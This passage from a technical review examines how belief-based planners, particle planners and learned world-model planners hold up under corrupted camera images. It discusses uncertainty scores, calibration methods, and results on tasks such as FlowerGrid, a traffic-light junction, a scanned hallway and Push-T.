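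The researchers ran POMCP for only ten episodes, presumably because they allowed it ten minutes of computing per step. At five steps per episode, 1,000 episodes would have taken over a month on one machine. With ten episodes, a single crossing on red changes the average by about 8 points, so POMCP's score of −15.7 is weak evidence of whether it is better or worse than the no-vision agent.

There are ways to get more from a small number of trials. Snyder and colleagues award points for partial progress, since a robot that does 90 per cent of a task is better than one that never moves, although both count as failures. They also let the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their test starts with a value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

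$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

where the two $r$ terms are the agents' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 set from earlier trials. If the new agent is no better than the old one, the chance that this value ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the experimenter checks. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight straight pairs in which only the new agent succeeds would be enough. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size.

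Publishing the result of every episode would also help, because readers could then compare two agents on the same starting positions. Most papers on robot arms publish only averages. In their audit of robot benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues could use those averages to prove statistical significance for only 19.8 per cent of the new records claimed on LIBERO. Many of the other gains may be real, but the averages are often not enough to tell.

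### Training the agent again

Schäfers and colleagues publish confidence intervals for "the tested policy", meaning one finished agent. The intervals don't include variation from retraining the classifier with different random starting weights or rerunning the planner. HSVI explores partly at random and stops after 300 seconds, so it wouldn't produce exactly the same policy twice. Schäfers and colleagues don't report repeating either step.

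Retraining the same agent can change its score a good deal. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained the same robot controller three times on kitchen tasks and got success rates of 28.2, 29.1 and 32.3 per cent, though the ranking of the four image encoders it compared stayed the same. Such variation is hard to measure in small experiments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) trained a robot arm three times to pick up a cylinder, with final success rates of 82.5, 85 and 92.5 per cent. But each figure comes from only 40 trials and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance in the trials could explain the whole spread.

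Reveron-Fonseca separated the two sources of variation by training 60 agents and testing each one several times. The gap between agents with and without memory varied from one pair of training runs to the next, and chance in the test episodes explained only a quarter of that variation. The rest came from differences between the trained agents, which more testing can't remove. Detecting a true gap of 10 points would take 11 pairs of training runs, and a gap of 5 points would take 43. Testing each agent three times as much would only reduce the 43 pairs to 36.

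Three training runs can make a score look more precise than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compared confidence intervals from 3 runs and 20 runs. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs because the first three happened to have similar scores.

This kind of variation probably affects DQN more than the classifier-based agents, because learning by trial and error is especially sensitive to its random start. DQN's score of 0.01 on the large FrozenLake map could be the result of one unlucky run. PBP-HSVI and PSRL-HSVI share a classifier, so an unusually good one would help both, and the planner's randomness alone can't explain the 11.5-point gap between them on FlowerGrid. But a better classifier would narrow that gap, because each classification error lowers PSRL-HSVI's score more.

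The choice of test images adds another kind of uncertainty that more episodes can't reduce. A thousand trips through the junction reuse the same few hundred photographs, perhaps only nine of them of yellow lights, and a classifier that misreads one of those nine will misread it every time it appears. Reveron-Fonseca found the same problem with maps. Twenty-one pairs of training runs were enough to estimate the gap between two agents to within 5 points on a fixed set of 64 maps, but a claim about new maps would have needed 178 pairs. Adding maps would have been better than adding runs, and the equivalent for a planner that relies on a camera is adding photographs of other traffic lights.

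## Belief-based planners under corruption

On clean images, an agent that treats each new reading as its whole belief does about as well as one that keeps a full belief, except on FlowerGrid. Schäfers and colleagues then ran two tests in which they raised the noise probability from 0 to 1. The first used partly noisy images, which the classifier classifies correctly about 40 per cent of the time, and the second used images of pure noise.

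### Returns as the noise increased

On FlowerGrid and both FrozenLake maps, the returns of all three versions of PBP-HSVI fell more slowly than those of the other methods as the noise probability rose, and they stayed above the no-vision agent's return until almost every image was noisy. The version that discards uncertain readings beat the no-vision agent at every noise probability. On FlowerGrid, its return was 52.3 on clean images and never fell much below 45, whatever the share of partly noisy images, while the no-vision agent's return was 24.3.

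Among the learning agents, DQN did about as well as the belief-based agents at the junction and on the small FrozenLake map when the images were partly noisy, but worse in every other case. PSRL-DQN was comparable to the belief-based agents at the junction and on FrozenLake, but worse on FlowerGrid. Both learning agents sometimes did much worse than an agent with no camera. DQN's better results with partial noise may come from its training on noisy planning images, since partly noisy images still contain some signal, unlike pure noise.

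All three versions of the belief-based agent lost more at the junction than in the other tasks. The lowest returns that Schäfers and colleagues plot for the junction are around −40. A car that never moves loses 1 point per step, which with a discount factor of 0.95 adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 points, so an agent with a return of −40 did worse than if it had never moved.

### Why a bad reading matters less on a grid

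A belief-based agent combines each image with what it already knew, which rules out most misreadings on FlowerGrid. Each move takes the agent to the intended cell with probability 0.6, and otherwise leaves it where it was or moves it to a random neighbouring cell. An agent that knows its cell can be in at most five of the 25 cells one step later. If those five share the remaining 0.4 equally, the intended cell has probability 0.68 and each of the others 0.08.

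Suppose a noisy photograph then leads the classifier to assign probability 0.9 to a flower on the far side of the grid and to spread the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 24 species. The agent cannot be on the far side, so the belief update multiplies that 0.9 by zero. The five possible cells all have the same classifier probability, so the belief is the same as it would have been without the image.

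A misreading does harm if it points to one of the four wrong cells the agent could have reached. If the classifier gives one of those cells a probability of 0.9, the agent's belief in it jumps from 0.08 to 0.95. But if errors are spread evenly over the 24 wrong species, only one in six points to such a cell. PSRL-HSVI lacks this protection because it adopts every misreading as its belief. It can then pick a poisonous flower, which loses 10 points and ends the episode before the agent can earn the 100 points for reaching the far corner.

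Memory gives the car less protection, because there are only three colours and the light changes often. Suppose the car's belief is 0.9 red, with the rest split equally between green and yellow. One step later it predicts green with probability 0.08. If the classifier then misreads the light as green with a confidence of 0.98, that single error raises the belief in green to 0.89. This calculation assumes that a red light stays red with probability 0.8 and turns yellow with probability 0.2. The published values are 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, so one of them is presumably a misprint.

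### Lost information and false confidence

Schäfers and colleagues attribute the junction result to the classifier's overconfidence. But the classifier's accuracy on noisy images is also close to chance, so its readings of them would be of little use even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

The size of the loss helps to separate the two. Useless images alone should not push a good planner much below the no-vision agent's return of −15.4, because the car could ignore them. If the oracle agent's return of −3.32 comes entirely from waiting for a safe moment to cross, it finds one on about one step in five. On that rough estimate, a car that recognised every noisy image and crossed only on clean ones would have a return of about −6 with half the images noisy, −10 with three quarters and −14 with nine tenths. Its return would fall fairly gradually and end near the no-vision agent's.

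The ordinary version of PBP-HSVI seems to have fallen much further. When most images were partly noisy, the best threshold version beat it by roughly 15 points. A threshold version that discards nearly everything can't be expected to do much better than −15.4, which would put the ordinary version at around −30. On this estimate, lost information could account for roughly the first 12 points of the fall, and overconfidence for about 15 more. So the researchers' explanation is probably right about the worst losses, but the noise level they chose would have lowered the car's score even without overconfidence. Recalibrating the classifier on noisy images and rerunning the test would check this, since it would remove the overconfidence without changing the classifier's accuracy.

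### Discarding or diluting a reading

Schäfers and colleagues try two remedies. Both need an uncertainty score $u(z_v)$ for each image, which should be high when the classifier is likely to be wrong. The threshold method discards the reading if the score is above a limit $\varepsilon$, normally 0.1, and puts a uniform distribution over the $|S_v|$ possible readings in its place:

$$f_{\text{threshold}}(s_v\mid z_v)=\begin{cases}f(s_v\mid z_v) & \text{if } u(z_v)\le\varepsilon\\[2pt] 1/|S_v| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

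A uniform reading multiplies every state by the same number, so it has no effect on the belief. The agent then relies on its prediction and its other sensors. The weighting method instead blends the reading with the uniform distribution:

$$f_{\text{weighted}}(s_v\mid z_v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u(z_v)}{|S_v|}+\big(1-u(z_v)\big)f(s_v\mid z_v) & \text{if } u(z_v)<0.5\\[6pt] 1/|S_v| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

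This blend is correct if $u$ is the probability that the image is uninformative. If $u$ is above zero, the blend also gives every colour a nonzero probability, which avoids the empty beliefs that force the agent to restart from a uniform one.

Neither remedy helps much if the uncertainty score is wrong. In the earlier example, the car predicts red 0.7, green 0.2 and yellow 0.1, and the classifier misreads a red light, assigning green a probability of 0.98. The ordinary update puts green at 0.96. If the uncertainty score is only 0.02, the threshold method keeps the reading, so green stays at 0.96. The weighting method changes the reading to 0.967 for green and 0.016 for each of the others, which lowers the updated belief in green to about 0.94. This raises the expected loss from driving on from 3.4 points to 5.6, which is still low enough to make driving on attractive compared with waiting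 several more steps.

With a score of 0.3, the same blend would put the belief in green at 0.65 and in red at 0.31, and the car would wait. The weighting jumps at a score of 0.5, although Schäfers and colleagues describe it as a smooth interpolation. The belief in green is 0.49 just below that score and drops to the predicted 0.20 once the score reaches 0.5.

### Three ways to score uncertainty

The simplest score is one minus the classifier's top probability:

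$$u(z_v)=1-\max_i f(l_i\mid z_v)$$

Here $l_i$ are the possible labels. A reading of 0.98 for green has a score of 0.02. Because the score is computed from the classifier's confidence, it is low for confident errors, which do the most damage.

Entropy uses all the probabilities and measures how spread out they are:

$$u(z_v)=-\sum_i f(l_i\mid z_v)\log_2 f(l_i\mid z_v)$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The maximum is 1.58 bits for three colour labels and 4.64 bits for 25 flower labels.

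Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time. Designers normally use dropout only in training, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one unit. When it is used after training, disagreement between the runs is a sign of uncertainty, and this is the default score in the experiments.

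Schäfers and colleagues compared the three scores with a threshold of 0.1. They found little difference on FlowerGrid, where top probability did slightly better than the others, but at the junction it did significantly worse. The lowest returns in that comparison are around −30, which seems to be about what the ordinary version got, so the threshold was probably catching very few of the bad readings. Whether the threshold agent avoids doing worse than the no-vision agent therefore depends on which score it uses.

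The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a limit of 0.1 is stricter for entropy than for top probability. A misreading with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a top-probability score of 0.02, well under the limit, but its entropy is 0.16 bits, or 0.102 when divided by the maximum of 1.58 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy version would therefore discard this misreading on either scale, while the top-probability version would keep it. A top-probability limit of 0.01 might have done nearly as well as the entropy version.

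### When a low threshold helps

Schäfers and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At the junction, lower thresholds improved the return when the noise probability was high. On FlowerGrid they made it worse, by at least about 10 points in the worst case, and the agent did best when it discarded nothing. Even on clean images, a threshold of 0.1 reduced the return there by about 4 points.

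They suggest this is because the flower classifier, when unsure, is often choosing between just a few species. Suppose it gives 0.5 to one species, 0.4 to another and shares the last 0.1 among the other 23. This reading would probably count as uncertain on all three scores. But it nearly rules out 23 cells, and if the two likely flowers grow in different parts of the grid, the agent can use its record of its movements to tell which one it is looking at. The threshold method discards all of this information, whereas at the junction a noisy reading contains almost no useful information to discard.

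The researchers recommend the weighting method because it did well in both tasks and has no threshold to tune. However, it still has a fixed cut-off at 0.5, and the effect of that cut-off depends on how the score is scaled.

### Calibration fitted on clean images

Temperature scaling, which the researchers applied to all three classifiers, uses the same temperature for every image. Suppose the traffic-light classifier gives odds of 98 to 1 on both clean and noisy images, although the correct odds for a noisy reading are only about 4 to 3. A temperature of about 16 would turn 98 to 1 into 4 to 3, but it would do the same to the clean readings, and the car would hardly ever reach the confidence it needs to cross. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use the method on degraded images and explains that it redistributes probability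 but can't create a signal that isn't there.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how such methods hold up when the data change. They tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. One of their measures was expected calibration error, for which the researcher sorts the readings into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

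$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b)-\text{conf}(S_b)\big|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of readings in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of readings. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, and on average is 90 per cent confident but right only 40 per cent of the time, its calibration error is 0.5.

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave low errors on clean and mildly corrupted images, but much higher errors as the corruption grew. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts, did best. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from size alone.

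In their tests, dropout throughout the network did better than temperature scaling, but on shifted images, dropout just before the last layer did worse than an ordinary network with no correction. The traffic-light and FrozenLake classifiers have their dropout just before the last layer, so every run on an image starts from the same features. If the earlier layers turn a noisy red light into features typical of a green one, the runs will mostly agree on green. Monte Carlo dropout still beat top probability at the junction, but dropout in more layers, or a small ensemble, might have caught more of the confident errors.

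*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) later confirmed the problem with temperature scaling. On corrupted photographs, calibration error rose steadily with severity for every method it tested, including its own. Standard temperature scaling often helped, but it got much worse under severe corruption, especially under random noise, including impulse noise, the closest relative of salt-and-pepper noise in the usual set of corruptions. The paper's own method, which adapts the temperature, had the lowest average error at all five severities among methods that need no extra images.

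*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers built much like the traffic-light one, with a small trained part on top of a fixed pretrained network. It tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84% |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% |
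| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% |

Nearly all the networks became overconfident, and more so as the damage grew. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images didn't reduce the calibration error under cloud of severity 3. The error went from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The ranking of the 16 networks by calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under heavy cloud.

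Lehmann and colleagues also in effect tested the threshold method. They discarded the 10 per cent of readings with the lowest confidence and checked whether the rest were more accurate. They were on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for a few networks it turned slightly negative. At 15 per cent accuracy, few correct readings remain for any filter to keep, but the gain was already fading at milder levels of corruption. The researchers suggest using a warning signal other than the classifier's confidence, such as the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images. A planner could use this distance as its uncertainty score without changing the two formulas.

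Lehmann and colleagues tried two other fixes. Averaging five separately trained copies of the small trained part helped somewhat under cloud of severity 3 but left large calibration errors. Replacing that part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions include uncertainty estimates, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

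Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found the same trade-off with natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, the most reliable method was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for fitting the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on the changed images in every task, though it often made calibration somewhat worse on the original ones. The method didn't carry over to ensembles, which did best when the researchers calibrated each member on ordinary images before averaging. Starting from a large pretrained model helped both single models and ensembles.

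The value of that trade depends on how much errors reduce the planner's returns. A car with an underconfident classifier loses 1 point for each extra look it takes, but an overconfident classifier may lose it 100 points at once. On FlowerGrid, where the agent's movements already filter out most errors, weaker readings would be more of a loss. Schäfers and colleagues calibrated their classifiers only with temperature scaling, so their experiments don't show whether ensembles or added texture pictures would raise a planner's returns.

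### Beliefs made of samples

HSVI works with an exact list of probabilities, which is practical only if there are fairly few states. POMCP uses 1,000 guessed states, called particles, and the share of particles in a state stands for its probability. To see how much this approximation suffers under noise, Schäfers and colleagues measured the distance between the exact belief $b$ and the particles' belief $\hat b$:

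$$d(b,\hat b)=\sum_{s}\big|b(s)-\hat b(s)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and 2 if they have no state in common. The planner replaces 5 per cent of the particles at random to keep them varied, so a distance of about 0.1 is normal. The distances were only slightly higher than that with little noise. They rose as noise increased but stayed below 0.4 in every task except the large FrozenLake map, where the highest was 0.7, which means the two beliefs still shared 65 per cent of their probability.

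Part of the rise is expected, because noise leaves the agent unsure where it is, so the particles have to cover more states. If 1,000 particles were spread evenly over the 64 positions of the large map, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.2. The rest may come from small errors that carry over from one step to the next.

A small distance doesn't mean that the belief is true. Both beliefs use the same classifier, so if it confidently mistakes red for green, both will move to green and the distance will stay small. POMCP's returns under noise fell only slightly on FlowerGrid, and at high noise probabilities they were better than those of PSRL-HSVI and DQN on both FrozenLake maps, though each score comes from just ten episodes.

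### Visual Tree Search

Visual Tree Search, the 2023 system of Deglurkar and colleagues, also uses particles, but it gets information from images in a different way. Its agent can be anywhere on a continuous floor, so there is no list of positions for a classifier to choose from. Instead, an observation network $Z_\theta$ takes an image $o$ and a guessed position $s$ and scores how well they fit. Each of the system's 100 particles carries a weight $w$, which the score updates:

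$$w_{t+1}\;\propto\; w_t\cdot Z_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})$$

This plays the same role as the classifier's probabilities in the update of Schäfers and colleagues. A second network, the proposer, generates new positions to replace some of the particles, so that the agent can recover if all its guesses are wrong. The two networks are trained against each other, the proposer to generate positions that score well and the observation network to give the true position a higher score. A third network generates images for the planner's search. The planner also has a model of how the agent moves.

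The observation network has no memory of earlier images, so it can't use what the agent has already learned about its position. The agent worked out where it was and then sometimes lost its place again. The most effective remedy was to use the proposer less as the episode goes on. The proposer replaces 30 per cent of the particles at first, and that share shrinks by a tenth at every step.

The main test takes place in a hallway rendered from scans of a real building. The agent starts in a "dark" region, where salt-and-pepper noise covers 40 per cent of each 32-by-32-pixel image. It has to avoid a trap and reach a goal that is also in the dark. It can take a detour through a "light" region, where the images are clean, to find out where it is. The researchers trained the networks on randomly chosen positions, not on the agent's own trips, and raised the noise for the observation and proposer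 networks in stages, from none to 10, 20 and then 40 per cent.

They compared the system with three others. DualSMC uses a similar particle filter, but it plans without simulating future images, as if its uncertainty would vanish at the next step. DVRL learns its belief and its actions together and doesn't plan. PlaNet plans inside a learned world model. After training, they changed the damage in the dark region from random pixels to a 15-by-15-pixel black square that hid about 22 per cent of the image. PlaNet works with larger images, so its square was proportionally larger. Each test had 500 episodes.

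| Agent | Success, familiar noise | Success, black squares | Steps, familiar noise | Steps, black squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Tree Search | 99.6% | 97.0% | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| DualSMC | 99.0% | 78.3% | 22.7 | 46.4 |
| DVRL | 76.1% | 72.9% | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| PlaNet | 72.7% | 36.8% | 27.1 | 34.6 |

Visual Tree Search still succeeded nearly as often, but it needed almost twice as many steps. The average distance between its believed and true positions rose from 0.48 to 0.82, or from about two and a half steps' travel to four. The squares interfered with its perception and it compensated by taking more steps, which success rates alone would not have shown.

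Deglurkar and colleagues write that the other planners struggled with the squares, which is true of DualSMC and PlaNet but less so of DVRL. DVRL was a weak agent overall, but the squares lowered its score by only 3.2 points, well within the standard error of about 8 points on each of its scores. DualSMC failed far more often than Visual Tree Search under the squares, although their average position errors were close (0.91 and 0.82). This may mean that DualSMC's failures came more from its planner than from its perception, but the position errors cover only the episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

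DualSMC's scores also exclude the four of its ten training runs in which it never learned to reach the goal. All ten Visual Tree Search runs succeeded, taking 9.4 hours each on average, compared with 20.3 for DualSMC's successful runs. However, Visual Tree Search makes decisions more slowly, at about 0.8 seconds per step compared with 0.06 for DualSMC.

In another test, the researchers added traps that none of the agents had met in training. Success rates hardly changed, but Visual Tree Search averaged a reward of 85.3, compared with 35.4 for PlaNet, 0.5 for DualSMC and −136.1 for DVRL. Its planner could account for the new penalties and steer round the traps, while the other agents walked through them. This advantage comes from replanning at every step and has little to do with vision. The system's remaining test, on a simpler task with 1,000 episodes, used four distance readings instead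 of images. Visual Tree Search succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.0 for DualSMC and 91.0 for DVRL, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

The paper's summary claims robustness to "different types of image noises" absent from training, but the black squares are the only new type it reports. The result on the noise used in training may be more interesting. The researchers had expected the agent to visit the light region first, but found that it could work out its position from the noisy images alone, given enough of them. Those images had 40 per cent of their pixels replaced, the same share as the traffic-light pictures that the classifier of Schäfers and colleagues could barely classify. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the difference in performance is that the hallway networks had trained on noise and the traffic-light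 classifier had not. If so, the noisy photographs of traffic lights may still show the colour well enough for a network trained on such noise to recognise it.

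## Planners that use a learned world model

PlaNet, the system that performed worst with the black squares in the scanned hallway, plans inside a learned world model. Most of the 2026 tests of such planners use Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block into position. The agent has an image of the current scene, an image of the goal, and a network that predicts the effects of its movements. It has no list of states and receives no rewards.

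### Searching through imagined outcomes

Let $z_t$ be the encoder's summary of the current image and $z_g$ its summary of the goal image, each a list of numbers. From $z_t$ and an action $a_t$, the predictor $f$ estimates the next summary:

$$\hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t)$$

By feeding each prediction back into $f$, the planner can imagine the result of a whole sequence of $H$ actions. It scores the sequence by the squared distance between the imagined end and the goal, so a lower score is better:

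$$J=\|\hat z_{t+H}-z_g\|^2$$

Some versions add up the distances at every step along the way.

There are far too many sequences to try them all, so most of these planners use the cross-entropy method, which gradually narrows a random search. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, it works like this:

1. For every number in the action sequence, start with a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.
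2. Draw 300 sequences at random from these curves.
3. Imagine the outcome of each sequence and calculate its score $J$.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores.
5. Reset the curves to the mean and spread of those 30.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 30 rounds in all, then use the final means as the plan.

To make one plan, the agent simulates 9,000 sequences of 25 small movements each. It carries out all of the plan's 25 movements before it looks again. An episode allows 50 movements, so the agent plans at most twice.

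A search this thorough can also find action sequences that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them. Maes and colleagues suspect this happened to TD-MPC2, another world model, which succeeded in only 12 per cent of Push-T episodes after learning from fixed recordings.

### Where a damaged image enters the plan

Suppose the summary is a single number, a block's position along a line, and each push adds its length to that number. The block is at 2 and the goal is at 10, so the right plan is to push by 8. If blur makes the encoder place the block at 5, the planner pushes by 5 and the block ends up at 7.

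Frequent replanning corrects a temporary perception error but not a persistent one. Here the block is at 7 and the goal is 10. If the next image is clean, the encoder outputs 7 and the planner pushes the block another 3. If the blur is still there and again adds 3, the encoder outputs 10 and the agent stops, leaving the block 3 short of the goal.

A damaged goal image can do the same harm. But if the blur shifts both readings by 3, the encoder places the block at 5 and the goal at 13, and the planner correctly pushes by 8. In this simple case, the error in the plan is the error in the goal summary minus the error in the starting summary. Real summaries have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their errors won't cancel so neatly, but damaging only the starting image still tests something different from damaging both.

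The predictor adds its own errors. It learned from summaries of clean images, so a damaged image may give it a summary unlike any in its training. Its first prediction can then be wrong even for a familiar action, and every later prediction builds on the first.

The belief-based car could use what it already knew about the light to outweigh one bad reading. Most of these planners lack that protection. Yamada and Tsai (2026), in *PhiJEPA*, point this out for DINO-WM, a widely used design. DINO-WM combines a fixed, pretrained image encoder called DINOv2 with a predictor trained on the task. The predictor receives a short history of image summaries, three frames in their experiments, but DINO-WM keeps no explicit belief. If an object blocks part of the scene, the summary includes that object and feeds directly into the predictions and the score. PlaNet and DreamerV3 carry a memory from step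 to step that works somewhat like a belief, although the black squares still halved PlaNet's success.

### Push-T, from familiar to altered scenes

Maes and colleagues take the starting image and the goal image from the same recording, 25 movements apart, so that the goal is always reachable. They make the test less and less familiar by moving from expert recordings in the training set to held-out expert recordings, then to recordings of random movements, and finally to random movements in scenes with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds.

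The evaluation covered 256 episodes at each stage. The model's prediction errors grew from stage to stage, but at every stage the errors in successful and failed episodes largely overlapped. A low prediction error was therefore a poor guide to whether the plan would work. One likely reason is that the total error includes errors in parts of the scene that don't affect the task.

They also started from the recordings of random movements and altered one property at a time. LeWM and PLDM, two of the models in the table, learn their encoders from Push-T itself.

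| Recordings and alteration | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unaltered | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random, unaltered | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random, new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random, new block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random, new pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Random, new block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

DINO-WM's largest drop, from 92 to 20 per cent, came when only the starting positions and goals changed, not the scene's appearance. Comparing its score on a new background with its 92 per cent on expert recordings therefore overstates the effect of colour. The gap is 82 points, but the colour change accounts for about 10 of them. For LeWM, the same gap is 88 points, of which the colour change accounts for about 45.

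The new background is the clearest test of vision here because, unlike a new block shape, it does not change the physics. DINO-WM seems the least sensitive to colour, but its score was already low and could not fall much further. The scores for altered scenes are all even numbers, which suggests 50 episodes each, so differences of a few points between them are not meaningful.

Maes and colleagues then tested LeWM on backgrounds from across the colour wheel. It still worked on pale colours and green, but its success rate fell sharply on strong red, blue and purple. Green is also the colour of a fixed T-shaped marker in the normal scene. They suggest that the model had learned particular contrasts between objects and background instead of the task's geometry. In another test, they scattered coloured squares over the scene. A few squares had little effect on the models, but performance fell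 quickly as more were added.

### One planner, four encoders

These comparisons change the encoder, the predictor and the training method together. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* changes only the encoder, comparing four frozen video encoders of similar size on a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer or closes a door.

V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting summaries of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 by reconstructing the hidden pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos with text. The researchers added severe impulse noise or severe snow to the images, or blanked out 30 per cent of the small blocks that make up each video clip. The table shows how many of 60 episodes succeeded.

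| Encoder | Clean | Noise | Snow | Missing blocks | All damaged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 59 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 83 of 180 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58 | 11 | 16 | 13 | 40 of 180 |
| VideoPrism | 19 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 of 180 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 180 |

The paper's explanation is that an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels has to record textures and lighting, which corruption changes, while an encoder trained to predict summaries can leave them out. The results fit this, but V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 both predict summaries, and 2.1 completed twice as many damaged episodes, so other details of training must also matter a lot. The four encoders also differ in training videos, image resolution and clip length. The amount of training video is a less likely cause, because an older V-JEPA trained on about a tenth as much nearly matched V-JEPA 2 in separate tests of the encoders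 alone.

VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 also failed about two thirds of the clean episodes, which partly explains their low scores. However, their success rates fell from the clean level by a larger percentage than V-JEPA 2.1's did.

V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 28 episodes under snow, a rate of 47 per cent. The paper reports separately that it closed the door in 28 of 30 snowy episodes, so all its successes came from that task and it never opened the drawer. Pushing a door shut tolerates an error of a centimetre or two better than grasping a drawer handle does.

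The researchers also tested whether the planner needed a trained world model by giving it an untrained predictor. Door-closing successes fell from 28 in 30 to none with V-JEPA 2.1 on snowy images, but only from 28 to 27 with V-JEPA 2 on clean images. The planner can succeed without a trained predictor because it follows a series of intermediate images from an expert's run, and on an easy task it is enough to keep moving towards the next image. Every encoder had this same help, but it probably made the success rates higher than they would be with a single goal image.

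V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35 of 40 episodes with clean images on a window-opening task that none of the predictors had trained on. The new task lowered its success rate much less than snow in the images did on a familiar task.

Engineers can measure how much an encoder's summaries change when the image is damaged without having to run a planner, but this is an unreliable test of robustness because a summary can stay nearly constant if it contains little of what the task requires. VideoPrism does best on this measure. When half the blocks in a clip were missing, the similarity between its clean and damaged summaries stayed at about 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But a classifier working from the damaged summaries named the right action only 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with around 20 per cent on clean clips. The summaries of V-JEPA 2.1 changed more, yet its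 classifier was still right 46.1 per cent of the time.

### Filling in missing regions

When something blocks the camera's view, Yamada and Tsai replace the encoder's summaries of the covered parts of the image with predictions from a second network. The encoder divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and produces a summary of each. During training it sees only a quarter of the patches, and the second network has to predict the summaries of the hidden ones. Designers normally discard the second network once the encoder is trained, but Yamada and Tsai keep it for this repair.

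The network also learns to work from corrupted images. Its encoder receives a corrupted image, and the network first predicts what the hidden patches would look like in a copy with a different, randomly chosen corruption. A second step turns this prediction into the summary of a clean patch. Because the network can't predict the other corruption, it does best by predicting what the two copies have in common.

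The test used DINO-WM planners built on several encoders, with a magenta patch covering the block in Push-T. The goal image was left clean. The agent made one plan and carried it out without seeing any new images, so it could not correct mistakes along the way. Each figure below is a success rate over 150 episodes. Simple I-JEPA is a version of the encoder that was not trained on corrupted images. For iBOT, another pretrained encoder, a separate network filled in the covered pixels before the image reached the encoder.

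| Starting image | PhiJEPA, no repair | PhiJEPA, filled in | Simple I-JEPA, filled in | iBOT, painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block covered | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Block covered, moderate blur | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Block covered, strong blur | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

PhiJEPA had a success rate of 0.80 with a clean view of the whole scene, so filling in the covered part recovered a little over half of the success lost to the cover. Most of that gain didn't need a trained network, since copying the summary of the nearest visible patch raised the success rate from 0.33 to 0.55. Simple I-JEPA did about as well as PhiJEPA when the rest of the image was sharp.

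Training on corrupted images helped once the visible part of the image was also blurred. PhiJEPA then reached 0.65 and Simple I-JEPA 0.25. Under the strong blur, which went beyond anything in PhiJEPA's training, painting over the pixels did at least as well as PhiJEPA.

Painting is the more general repair because it works on the image and doesn't depend on how the encoder was built. In principle, it could also remove a distracting object before it affects the predictor. But the results varied with the encoder. Painting raised success from 0.18 to 0.43 for iBOT and from 0.29 to 0.45 for an encoder called LeJEPA, but didn't help DINOv2, which went from 0.28 to 0.26.

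Both repairs require the agent to identify the bad patches. In this test a program could find them by their magenta colour, which wouldn't work for snow or a passing hand. The cover also always lay on the block, so its position revealed roughly where the block was. A cover that sometimes hid an empty part of the table would be a harder test. If the visible patches don't show how the block is turned, the network may fill in a plausible block at the wrong angle, and the planner will treat that block like any other part of the image.

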